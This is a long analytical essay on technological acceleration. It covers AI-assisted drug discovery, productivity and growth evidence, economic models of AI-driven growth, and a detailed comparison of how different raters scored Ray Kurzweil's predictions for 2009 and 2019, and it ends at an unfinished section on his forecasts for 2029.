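The best argument that converging technologies speed each other up is that the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of technologies. Ten technologies make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make 499,500, not counting groups of three or more. If even a small fixed share of the pairs is useful, inventors should never run out of ideas.

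The economist Martin Weitzman built a growth model on this argument in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He found that the number of possible ideas soon stops limiting growth, and that people's capacity to turn ideas into something usable limits it instead. A laboratory that can test 100 combinations a year gains little when the number of untested ones rises from 5,000 to 500,000, unless it also gets better at choosing which to test.

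Patents give some evidence of whether technologies have been converging. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2015), Hyejin Youn and colleagues studied US patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes that the patent office assigns to the technologies in each invention. About 77% of patents had at least two codes, so combining technologies is the normal way to invent. The balance between new combinations and refinements of old ones stayed roughly constant, and the number of new combinations grew because the number of patents grew. Entirely new codes became much rarer. These findings count against the idea that inventors had entered a new era of convergence by 2010, though the data end before the recent advances in AI.

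Unusual combinations are also not clearly better. *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (Lee Fleming, 2001) found that patents with unfamiliar components or combinations were less useful on average, judging by how often later patents cited them. Their usefulness also varied more, so they included both more failures and more breakthroughs. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Brian Uzzi and colleagues, 2013) examined 17.9 million scientific papers. Those that drew mostly on conventional combinations of earlier work and added a few unusual ones were the most likely to become highly cited, at about twice the rate of other papers.

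These studies support mixing fields in moderation, but citations measure influence, not speed, so they can't show that fields accelerate one another. Improvement rates estimated from patents are more relevant. The fast-improving technologies are concentrated in computing and communications, which is evidence against the idea that all fields are merging into one process. If they were merging, the slower fields should be catching up, and nobody has shown that they are.

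### From protein structures to drug trials

AI provides the strongest recent evidence for spillover, because it can help choose which possibilities to test, the step that limits growth in Weitzman's model. *Convergence* claims that drug development is accelerating because AI, quantum computing and other technologies are converging on it. AI has affected the stages of drug development very differently.

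A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and most drugs work by fitting into part of a protein. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could. By 2022 the company had released more than 200 million predictions, while biologists had found roughly 200,000 structures by experiment in half a century. Predictions are less reliable for some proteins, especially flexible ones, but AlphaFold 2 made this one step of research far faster.

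AlphaFold has also helped with the next step, finding a molecule that binds to the protein. In *AlphaFold Accelerates Artificial Intelligence Powered Drug Discovery*, Feng Ren and colleagues (2023) chose a protein linked to liver cancer that had no experimental structure. They used AlphaFold's prediction and software that designs molecules, made only seven compounds and found one that bound to the protein within 30 days. It bound fairly weakly, so it was a starting point for developing a drug.

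Rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung-scarring disease, has got much further. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein it targets and to design the molecule.

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's shape | Usually minutes or hours, instead of months or years |
| Finding a first molecule that binds | 30 days, in the liver cancer example |
| Going from a target to a candidate drug | About 18 months, for rentosertib |
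| Going from that candidate to published results of a mid-stage trial | More than four years, for rentosertib |

In trial results published in June 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. But the trial had only 71 patients, divided among four groups, so establishing whether the drug works will take larger and longer trials.

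Faster discovery can shorten only one part of drug development. Suppose discovery takes five years and trials and approval take another seven. Making discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 7.5, and even instant discovery would leave seven years. AI may help to recruit patients or choose doses, but finding out whether a treatment still works after two years takes two years.

AI could still make a big difference by producing drug candidates that fail less often. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase I trials, which mainly test safety, compared with the usual rate of about 40–65%. If a company raised its phase I success rate from 50% to 85% and nothing else changed, the same number of candidates would yield 1.7 times as many approved drugs.

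In phase II, where researchers find out whether a drug helps patients, the success rate was about 40%, close to the historical average. The sample was small, but the result makes sense, because AI can design a safe molecule that fits its target and the drug will still fail if blocking that target doesn't treat the disease. Recursion, for example, used machine learning on images of cells to find a drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. It dropped the drug in May 2025, after longer follow-up hadn't confirmed the early signs of benefit.

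## What economic growth and research productivity show

The development of a single drug or aircraft can stall for reasons specific to it. But if technology as a whole were accelerating, output per hour worked would be growing faster and faster. Governments have measured output per hour for decades, so economists can check whether this is happening.

### Nordhaus's six tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a growth model of Kurzweil's forecast. In the model, information capital, such as computers and software, gets cheaper every year. How much this raises growth depends on how easily information capital can replace workers, buildings and ordinary machines.

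Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of information capital falls by 1% relative to other inputs, firms use about σ% more of it relative to them. For a constant σ, information capital's share of income, s, follows

s/(1 − s) = c(I/X)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where I is the amount of information capital, X is the amount of everything else and c is a constant. Output grows at roughly s times the growth rate of I, plus (1 − s) times the growth rate of X.

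Suppose σ is 1.25, information capital starts with 5% of income, and it grows 30 percentage points a year faster than the other inputs. At first it adds 1.5 points to annual growth. After about 50 years its share reaches half, and it adds 15 points. With σ at 0.8, the share shrinks instead, and the extra growth fades because the slower-growing inputs limit output. In Nordhaus's full model, people also reinvest part of the extra output in more information capital, so growth keeps accelerating when σ is above 1.

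An economy on that path should show six symptoms. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises what Nordhaus found in the American data:

| Expected near a Singularity | What Nordhaus found | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | No |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising by about half a point a year | Yes, but about a century away |
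| Capital goods become very cheap | Outside computing, prices were falling slowly | No |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking | No |
| Information capital dominates the capital stock | Its share was rising | Yes, but more than a century away |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Wage growth was slowing | No |

Nordhaus concluded that no Singularity was likely before 2100. He published a revised version in 2021, before the boom in generative AI.

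The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives newer American figures, for the third quarter, for three of the tests. Output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in that quarter, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly figures vary a lot (the first estimate for this one was 3.6%), and over the whole year productivity rose 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, so Nordhaus's "slowing" is out of date. But that is only slightly above the average of 2.2% since 1947.

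Workers received 52.7% of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Capital's share is still rising, as a Singularity would require, but if labour's share kept falling by half a percentage point a year, it would take another 105 years to reach zero. After inflation, hourly pay rose only 0.7% over the year, so the wage test still fails.

Output per hour in American factories has grown 0.3% a year since 2019, compared with 2.0% a year since 1987. These figures are the hardest in the release to reconcile with forecasts of abundance, because abundance depends on cheap physical goods.

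### More researchers for the same progress

Even steady progress has become more expensive to sustain. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Bloom and colleagues' best-known example of falling research productivity is Moore's law. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the fall in research productivity as 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that it halves about every 13 years.

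Kurzweil was right that people would put more and more resources into computing. But in his equations the growth rate rises in proportion to those resources, so with 18 times the research effort, chip density should now be growing about 18 times as fast. The extra effort only kept the rate roughly constant. The comparison is loose, since Kurzweil counts spending on machines and not researchers, but it suggests that the exponent p discussed earlier is below 1.

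Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on an early version of the study, objects to the word "harder". Chips had doubled in density about 25 times since the early 1970s, making them some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would therefore add 32 million times as much density as the first, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. The objection is fair, because a chip researcher now achieves far more in absolute terms than one did in 1970. But it doesn't support the forecasts, which need the *percentage* rate to hold steady or rise, and the number of people available to hire is limited.

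Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, attributes slow growth to the fact that the inventions that most changed daily life have already been made. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that electricity, running water, the combustion engine and modern medicine transformed nearly every part of daily life between 1870 and 1970, and that most of these changes, such as adding indoor plumbing to a house, can happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet and has not become faster since. In Gordon's view, computers changed a narrower range of activities, mainly communication, entertainment and office work, and raised productivity growth for only about a decade from the mid-1990s.

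Gordon also expected an ageing population and stagnating education to hold growth back, and forecast that output per hour would rise by 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. So far his forecast looks too gloomy. His explanation of the past could still be right, though, and a return to the post-war average isn't the acceleration Kurzweil describes.

### Why the gains might not show yet

Growth may have accelerated without showing up in the statistics. GDP mostly counts what people pay for, so free maps and encyclopedias barely register. Khanna (2026) reports in *Now you see it, now you don’t* that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence applies a version of this argument to AI, and thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may hardly appear in the figures.

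GDP certainly misses some benefits, but it also missed much of the value of antibiotics and indoor plumbing, so the argument works only if the uncounted part is growing fast. The economist Chad Syverson checked this for the American slowdown after 2004 in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). If productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, Americans would have produced roughly $3 trillion more a year by 2015. Estimates of the uncounted value of digital services fell far short of that.

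A more convincing reply is that new technologies take time to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s, after owners had replaced the central engine with a small motor on each machine and rearranged the buildings to suit. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare three inventions in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had light bulbs. The dynamo kept prompting further inventions, and the microscope made research itself more productive. They think generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

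The evidence so far fits an early stage of adoption. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity still appeared small. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mainly to causes that predate generative AI. Fortune (2026) reported a Bank of America estimate that puts AI's visible effect at 0.1%, against global growth of 3.5%. The bank's economists think the eventual boost could be ten times larger, or 1%, which would be worth a lot of money but fall far short of a Singularity.

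Kurzweil can't lean on delay as heavily as other people can, because he also argues that each new technology spreads faster than the last.

Automated research could matter much more because it would remove the constraint that Bloom and colleagues measured. If software can do a researcher's job, the number of researchers can grow with the supply of chips instead of the number of people. More output then pays for more research, which raises output again. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones examine when this loop could lead to unbounded growth. A lot depends on whether any essential step still needs a person, because that step would hold back the rest, as clinical trials do in drug development. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such steps weak links and argue that they restrain explosive growth.

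### Cheap computing and its share of spending

The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) that computing could keep getting cheaper at the pace of Moore's law and do very little for economic growth. In one possible future, computers do much the same jobs as before at almost no cost, so computing becomes a negligible part of the economy and the rest carries on as usual. In the other, digital methods take over one activity after another, and each starts to improve at the speed of computing. Quiggin's example of the second was communications, where he put technical progress at 4–5% a year for decades and 70% a year after about 1990.

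Which future arrives depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which people buy more computing when its price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, total spending on computing is proportional to

price^(1 − ε)

If an economy spends $100, including $5 on computing, and the price of computing halves every two years, that price falls 32-fold in ten years. Computing's contribution to growth is roughly its share of spending multiplied by its rate of improvement, which is about 35% a year with continuous compounding. At the start, that contribution is 1.7 percentage points a year.

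| ε | Computing bought after 10 years | Spending on it, out of $100 | Contribution to annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 times as much | $0.88 | 0.3 points |
| 1 | 32 times as much | $5 | 1.7 points |
| 1.5 | 181 times as much | $28 | 9.8 points |

The technology is identical in all three rows. Growth stays steady only when ε is almost exactly 1, which is why Quiggin called it a knife-edge.

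He did suggest why demand might balance there. In problems like weather forecasting, each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the computing needed. If the value of computing to its users is a·ln(q), where q is the quantity and a is a constant, they buy more until the value of one more unit, a/q, equals the price. Total spending is then a, whatever the price.

In October 2026 Quiggin reposted his old review of Kurzweil's book as *The Singularity has been postponed*. In another repost in November, he wrote that IT's share of the economy had stayed broadly constant for decades, and asked whether AI would be different. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to take over the economy. Otherwise it may transform fields such as coding and mathematics but change others little, in which case most of the money invested in giant data centres will be lost. He found the second outcome a bit more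 plausible but said nobody could tell for sure.

Current prices give a first hint. AI companies charge by the token, a small chunk of text. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that token use on a panel of data from the payments company Ramp rose 11.1-fold while spending rose 4.7-fold. Prices fell and spending still went up, which looks like an elasticity above 1. However, the models also improved and more firms discovered them, so some of the increase would have happened at the old price. (Tunguz is also a venture capitalist.)

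Quiggin's October repost was a response to a joint post by two economists, Ben Moll and Alex Imas. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are "extremely bullish" about what AI will be able to do, and they show that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth. But they think this takes five things at once:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
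- People keep spending heavily on the things it automates.
- Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- Automated research makes technology itself improve explosively.

The second condition is close to Quiggin's argument. If AI makes software nearly free and people spend the savings on housing or live performances, growth depends on how fast those improve. Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They have also bet that American GDP per person won't grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033.

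They suspect that people in AI extrapolate from their surroundings to the whole economy. Quiggin made the same observation in 2005, when he wrote that people who spent their lives on computers saw unprecedented progress, while the average American took longer to drive to work than a generation earlier.

### A tenfold economy in ten years

At Diamandis's Abundance Summit in 2026, Elon Musk forecast that the economy would grow tenfold in ten years. That would require growth of about 26% a year (10^(1/10) − 1), which means doubling about every three years. According to Moll and Imas, Musk also endorsed a tweet by an Anthropic researcher about "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which they read as growth of 100% a year.

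Even forecasts from inside the AI industry can be much lower. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's institute, models three paths to 2030. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle gives their growth rates as 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. She compares these with the boost from broadband, which added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s.

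| Annual growth | Example | Size after 10 years | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | World economy now | 1.4 times | 67 years |
| 5% | Top of Moll and Imas's baseline | 1.6 times | 47 years |
| 10% | China's average for three decades after 1978 | 2.6 times | 24 years |
| 15.4% | Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario | 4.2 times | 16 years |
| 26% | Musk's forecast | 10 times | 10 years |

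China, the most favourable large precedent, would have needed 24 years. It was also catching up, so it could import machines and methods that richer countries had already developed. No economy at the technological frontier has sustained growth of close to 10% a year for a decade.

Each year of ordinary growth also raises the growth rate needed later to meet Musk's forecast. If the world economy grows 3.5% a year for the next three years, it will have to grow about 37% a year for the remaining seven.

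Slow growth so far is much weaker evidence against an acceleration later on. An economist in 1700 who extended the growth trend would have missed the Industrial Revolution. World output once took centuries to double, but Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* puts the recent doubling time at 20–25 years. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu argues that farming and then industry each brought much faster growth, so another jump would have precedents.

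Some models also predict a long period of ordinary growth before it accelerates. In an Epoch AI simulation, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated about 30% of useful tasks, but growth above 30% requires automating 50–70% of them. In a model by Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15% when AI does almost half of all cognitive work. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so today's ordinary growth is compatible with both models. It is equally compatible with the view of Moll and Imas, who expect growth to stay in single digits.

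The same doubt applies to Nordhaus's dates, because he extended slow trends from before generative AI. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income drops from 60% to 45% by 2030. That is nearly four points a year, about seven times as fast as the trend Nordhaus used for his estimate of a century. A drop that fast would show up in official statistics within a year or two.

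## Scoring Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Some of Kurzweil's forecasts are old enough to check. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described everyday life in 2009 and 2019 in detail, from the computers students would carry to the aircraft armies would use. Kurzweil scored his own 2009 predictions twice, at 94% and then 86%. Others have scored the same book at between 24% and 50%, and one critic, using a somewhat different list, got 7%.

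### Who scored what

Kurzweil first tallied his predictions in reply to the blogger Michael Anissimov, who had listed seven for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. According to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), a critical article in IEEE Spectrum by the science journalist John Rennie, Kurzweil answered that he had made 108 predictions. He called 89 of them entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. He rated three more as partly correct, two as about ten years off and one as simply wrong.

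Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) published a verdict and a defence for every prediction. He divided the 2009 material into 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The entirely and essentially correct predictions together make up 86% of the total, the figure that Diamandis and others quote.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, first rated ten of the book's 63 paragraphs about 2009, chosen at random. He judged five at least weakly true and four at least weakly false, and couldn't classify the other. Because one person's judgement is unreliable, he then asked nine volunteers to rate 172 predictions for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Of their assessments, 42% were on the true side and 46% on the false side. A second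 group, recruited through Youtopia, a website where people earned points for volunteering, was harsher, at 30% true and 57% false.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019. Thirty-four volunteers, who were told to ignore any effects of the pandemic, returned 3,078 assessments. About half of the assessments were "false" and another 15% were "weakly false".

The lowest score came from the programmer Dan Luu in 2022. Diamandis had repeated the 86% figure in an article that linked to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, so Luu scored that list as it stood when the article appeared. He found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate were right. Counting three borderline cases that he left out as right would make it 7 of 62, or 11%. The list includes predictions from Kurzweil's 1990 book, so Luu's score isn't exactly comparable with the others.

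| Rater | Sample | Scale | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first tally | 108 predictions for 2009 | Correct, essentially correct, partly correct, ten years off, wrong | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, full review | 147 for 2009 | Correct, essentially correct, partly correct, wrong | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong alone | 10 paragraphs for 2009 | True to false, in four steps | 50% | 40% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True to false, in five steps | 42% | 46% |
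| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | The same five steps | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers in 2020 | 105 for 2019 | The same five steps | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | 59, due between 1985 and 2019 | Right or wrong, as written | 7% | 93% |

"Right" includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true", and the rows that don't add up to 100% leave out partly correct and undecided cases.

### How one book can score 86% or 30%

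The scores depend heavily on how Kurzweil's text is divided into separate predictions. One of Armstrong's volunteers gave an example in the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so a failed forecast of intelligent roads scored 50%.

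Grading whole paragraphs, by contrast, lowers the score. If 70% of a forecaster's claims are true and each paragraph contains three independent claims, 34% of the paragraphs are entirely true. Another reader graded Armstrong's ten paragraphs by requiring every part to be basically right, and got 10–20% instead of 50%.

Splitting also lets one success count several times. At least nine of the predictions Kurzweil marks correct concern reading and navigation aids, mostly for children, dyslexic people and blind people. His evidence for all nine includes products or studies from companies he started. The pocket-sized reading machine he released in 2008 closely matches his description from 1999, but these achievements are better evidence of his skill as an inventor than of his ability to predict what other people will build.

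Even Kurzweil's own verdicts on the same claim can differ. Under computers, he predicted that people would create most text by dictation, though they would still use keyboards, and he marks this partly correct. He made the same prediction under education, where he marks it wrong.

A bigger source of disagreement is how widely people must use a technology before it counts. Kurzweil is often satisfied if somebody sells it:

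- He predicted that computers would routinely include cameras and reliably recognise their owners' faces. He marks this correct, while noting that face recognition wasn't yet in wide use.
- He predicted that phone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images. He marks this correct too, although most American mobile networks didn't yet offer video calling.
- As evidence that computers are commonly embedded in clothing, he cites a range of jackets, vests and trousers with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets.

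Kurzweil also defends his claim that three-dimensional chips were in common use by 2009. Rennie calls them a niche product and cites a market forecast that even by 2015 they would make up about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest. When critics said that displays projecting images into the eye hadn't arrived, Kurzweil replied that he had never said they would be common. Luu answers this kind of defence by noting that pilots already used head-mounted displays in 1999, so limited use ten years later can't confirm a forecast.

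Kurzweil is lenient about dates as well. He predicted that a supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops (20 million billion calculations per second) by 2009. The machine he cites in his defence, IBM's Roadrunner, reached a little over one. A critic called the prediction "laughably wrong", while Kurzweil called it essentially correct because IBM was already building a 20-petaflop machine, Sequoia, which went into operation in 2012. Both are partly right, because when computing speed grows exponentially at a steep rate, a forecast that is only a few years early can be many times too high.

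Kurzweil argues that his critics say he is off by decades or centuries, not a few years, so his vision will still have been essentially correct if a computer passes the Turing test in 2033 instead of 2029. That is a fair reply to somebody who thinks it will never happen. It fits less well with his own reason for studying trends, that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. As Rennie points out, a company that had planned its products around robot chauffeurs or widespread speech translation could have been in trouble.

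Leniency about dates appears to explain only a small part of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers'. Without the 12 near misses, his score would still be 78%, compared with their 42%. However, some of the evidence for his "correct" verdicts also dates from 2010, including Apple's video calls, so leniency may explain more of the gap than these figures suggest.

Vague wording leaves room for almost any verdict. Kurzweil marks as correct his forecast that, "despite occasional corrections", the decade to 2009 would bring continuous economic expansion and prosperity. The figures he prints show that American output fell by 2.4% in 2009, after inflation, and that output per person also fell in 2008. Over the decade, output per person rose by about 0.9% a year. An optimist can call that growth with a correction at the end, but it's hard to see what short of a collapse would have counted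 as a miss. He also gives himself partial credit for forecasting that the greatest gains would continue to be in the stock market. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was about 24% lower at the end of 2009 than at the end of 1999.

### How far the raters agreed

Raters disagreed even when they used the same list and scale. With answers scored from 1 for "true" to 5 for "false", the ratings for a typical 2019 prediction had a standard deviation of 0.97. An even spread across all five answers would give 1.4, and an even split between "true" and "false" would give 2. The most disputed prediction reached 1.7, so its raters had nearly split into two opposing groups. The raters were unanimous on only five predictions, all of which they judged false. Predictions about virtual reality did especially badly.

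The score also depends on how people combine the ratings. Counting every assessment in the 2020 exercise gives 12% "true", or 24% with "weakly true" included. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction and rounded to the nearest grade, which made only 3 of the 105 predictions (3%) "true" and 32 "false".

Rounding the average rating makes it hard for a prediction to count as "true". If eight raters out of ten call a prediction true and two call it false, the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Luu considers the pooled figures meaningless, partly because raters could skip predictions. That goes too far for 2019, because Armstrong sent each rater the list in random order, and excluding the four people who skipped any didn't noticeably change the results. Still, the pooled figures measure how often raters said "true", not the share of predictions that came true. The 2009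 results are less reliable because the direct volunteers gave only about three ratings per prediction.

Kurzweil's main complaint is that critics pick out his failures, and he mentions one who listed three accurate predictions and five false ones. This is a good answer to Anissimov, since no one can calculate a success rate from a list of seven apparent mistakes, but it doesn't answer Armstrong, whose raters worked from full lists.

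Kurzweil could more reasonably object that volunteers may not know about the products he cites. A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested testing this by showing raters Kurzweil's evidence and counting how many changed their minds. Another reader suggested giving some raters the opposite of each prediction, because people tend to agree with statements they are shown. Both tests would take little work and would help separate errors in the forecasts from errors in the scoring.

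### Three predictions, three sets of rules

Kurzweil interprets his own predictions generously and often counts early products as fulfilling them. In his ten-paragraph sample, Armstrong graded what the book literally said, but he allowed partial credit and accepted anything that came true by the end of 2011. Luu counted a prediction as correct only if the whole statement was true by its date.

| Prediction | Kurzweil's rules | Armstrong's rules | Luu's rules |
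|---|---|---|---|
| 2009: people mainly use portable computers, much lighter and thinner than before | Two hits | Hit | Hit |
| 2009: cables are disappearing, and computer components communicate wirelessly | Hit | Weakly true | Miss |
| 2019: life expectancy is over 100 | Miss | Miss | Miss |

The prediction about portable computers passes under any reasonable rule. Laptops outsold desktops worldwide for the first time in the third quarter of 2008, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million, and made up about 60% of sales in 2009. A typical laptop of the late 1990s weighed 7.1 pounds, and by 2010 some weighed less than 2.5. Rennie accepts the prediction too, and differs from Kurzweil only because Kurzweil splits the sentence in two and counts two successes.

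Kurzweil, Armstrong and Luu disagree about cables, and the table shows the verdict each of them gave. The prediction covered pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard. Kurzweil stresses that he wrote "disappearing", not "disappeared", and that wireless connections were spreading. Armstrong noted that his own office was full of cables but gave partial credit for the trend. One of his readers judged each device separately and found Kurzweil right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the other three. Luu wrote that cables hadn't come close to disappearing even by 2022.

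Checking each device separately is the fairest of these methods because Kurzweil named each one in his prediction. In his review, he gave all five a single grade.

Kurzweil's life expectancy prediction fails under every scoring rule, even one that is lenient about the date. In 2019, life expectancy was about 79 years in the United States and 84 in Japan. Luu estimates that American life expectancy was rising by 0.2 years per year around the time of the forecast. At that pace, the United States would need another century to reach the predicted 100.

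The mistake seems to have started with the data. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, but Luu found gains of 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which can't raise their life expectancy beyond that of the richest countries. Kurzweil also expected the yearly gain to exceed a full year by 2011, and he now gives 2032 as the date.

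### Compared with what?

A success rate means little without some idea of how hard the predictions were, which is the core of Rennie's critique. He argues that Kurzweil's clearest successes often lack originality and that many of the others have so many loopholes that they can hardly fail. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. He was wrong if he meant it literally, and if he meant that small devices would take over some of their work, that was already happening, since BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

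Rennie similarly argues that Kurzweil's most admired forecast was less original than his admirers think, though he accepts that it wasn't wrong. Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that people would use portable computers to reach worldwide networks of information. France had begun giving telephone subscribers free terminals for its Minitel service in 1981, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up numbers, buy tickets and talk to strangers.

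Kurzweil objected to the article, especially to the word "foolproof". An editor had inserted that word without Rennie's knowledge, and the magazine published a correction, which doesn't affect the article's examples.

Armstrong deliberately ignored originality. He argued that many revolutionary ideas look obvious once they have come true, so a later critic can't fairly mark them down without showing how widely people believed them at the time. The Minitel figures are this kind of evidence, but nobody has collected it for all 172 predictions.

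Armstrong considered even a 30% success rate much better than chance. That is probably true, but there is no obvious way to calculate the rate expected by chance. Random guesses would mostly be absurd, so beating them shows very little. A better baseline would be what an ordinary reader thought of the same predictions in 1999. One commenter had marked agreement or disagreement in the margins of the book while in high school, and offered to look for the copy. One teenager's notes would be weak evidence, but they would be a fairer comparison than chance.

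Luu did compare Kurzweil with other forecasters, using his own strict standard:

| Forecaster | Share of rated predictions that were right |
|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist and author | 3% |
| Ray Kurzweil | 7% |
| Patrick Dixon, business futurist | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% |

By this measure Kurzweil is fairly typical of professional futurists. But one person graded everybody, and the predictions varied in difficulty. Caplan got 100% largely by betting against other people's extreme claims. Luu argues that Kurzweil's few successes were also mostly safe predictions, such as continued economic growth and wider use of cochlear implants, so he doesn't deserve extra credit for boldness. The forecasters who did well on technology generally knew one field in depth.

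Kurzweil's predictions also lack probabilities. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which is the average of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a quarter of a forecaster's predictions come true. If the forecaster was certain of all of them, the score is 0.75. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and saying 25% every time would have scored 0.19. With probabilities attached, a bold forecaster can be wrong most of the time and still be useful, because readers know which predictions are long shots. Kurzweil wrote nearly all of his as plain statements of fact, so readers can't tell which ones he was less sure of.

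### Predictions that came true late

Some of the predictions that missed their dates have since come true. Kurzweil expected translating telephones to be in common use by 2009, and gave the example of an English speaker talking to a Japanese friend. Jibbigo, the app he cites as evidence, launched in October 2009 with only Spanish and English and added Japanese in 2010. In 2022 Luu still thought such software was only good enough to help tourists get around. Apple and Google have both offered live translation of phone calls since 2025, about 16 years after Kurzweil's date.

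Driverless cars also arrived late and in a different form. Kurzweil expected them mostly on intelligent highways. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but the intelligence is in the cars, and the services started on city streets. Computers that make art and music, which he expected by 2019, became widespread a few years later.

Other predictions still haven't come true. Kurzweil expected carbon nanotubes to be the main material for computer circuits by 2019, but chips are still made of silicon. He also expected realistic touch in virtual reality to become part of ordinary life, which hasn't happened. In 2010 he thought speech might overtake typing within ten years, but it didn't.

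In 2020, a commenter on Armstrong's results noted that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, but that his software forecasts were generally much better. Speech recognition and machine translation had become good only in the previous few years, and the commenter doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted this just by extending the trends of the time. This is probably the best argument for Kurzweil as a forecaster, because he expected neural networks to matter when many people would have dismissed the idea.

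Predictions that come true late should still be interpreted carefully. Most of Kurzweil's predictions describe changes that are unlikely to reverse, so his score will tend to rise over time even if technology improves slowly. A prediction can also come true for an unrelated reason. For example, he expected most meetings and teaching to be remote by 2019. This happened in 2020 because of the pandemic, and most pupils later returned to classrooms.

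Being late is also more serious than it sounds for somebody who forecasts exponential growth, because it can mean that the growth rate was wrong as well as the date. Suppose a forecaster expects a technology to double every year, but it doubles every two years. After ten years it has improved 32-fold instead of 1,024-fold. It reaches 1,024-fold ten years late, and the delay keeps growing, so a forecast for year 20 comes true in year 40.

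The fall from 42% for 2009 to 24% for 2019 fits a delay that grows the further ahead Kurzweil predicts, although different raters scored different predictions for the two years. He may always be ten years early, or he may expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does. One reader of the 2019 results thought the second explanation more likely. If he is always ten years early, most of the 2019 predictions should be true by 2029. If progress runs at half the speed he expects, they won't be true until 2039.

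## The forecasts for 2029 and later, as they stand in 2026

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has three years left, and it looks far more plausible now than when he made it. His forecasts about ageing, medical robots and brain implants are for the 2030s, and the technology for them is much further behind.

### Three wordings

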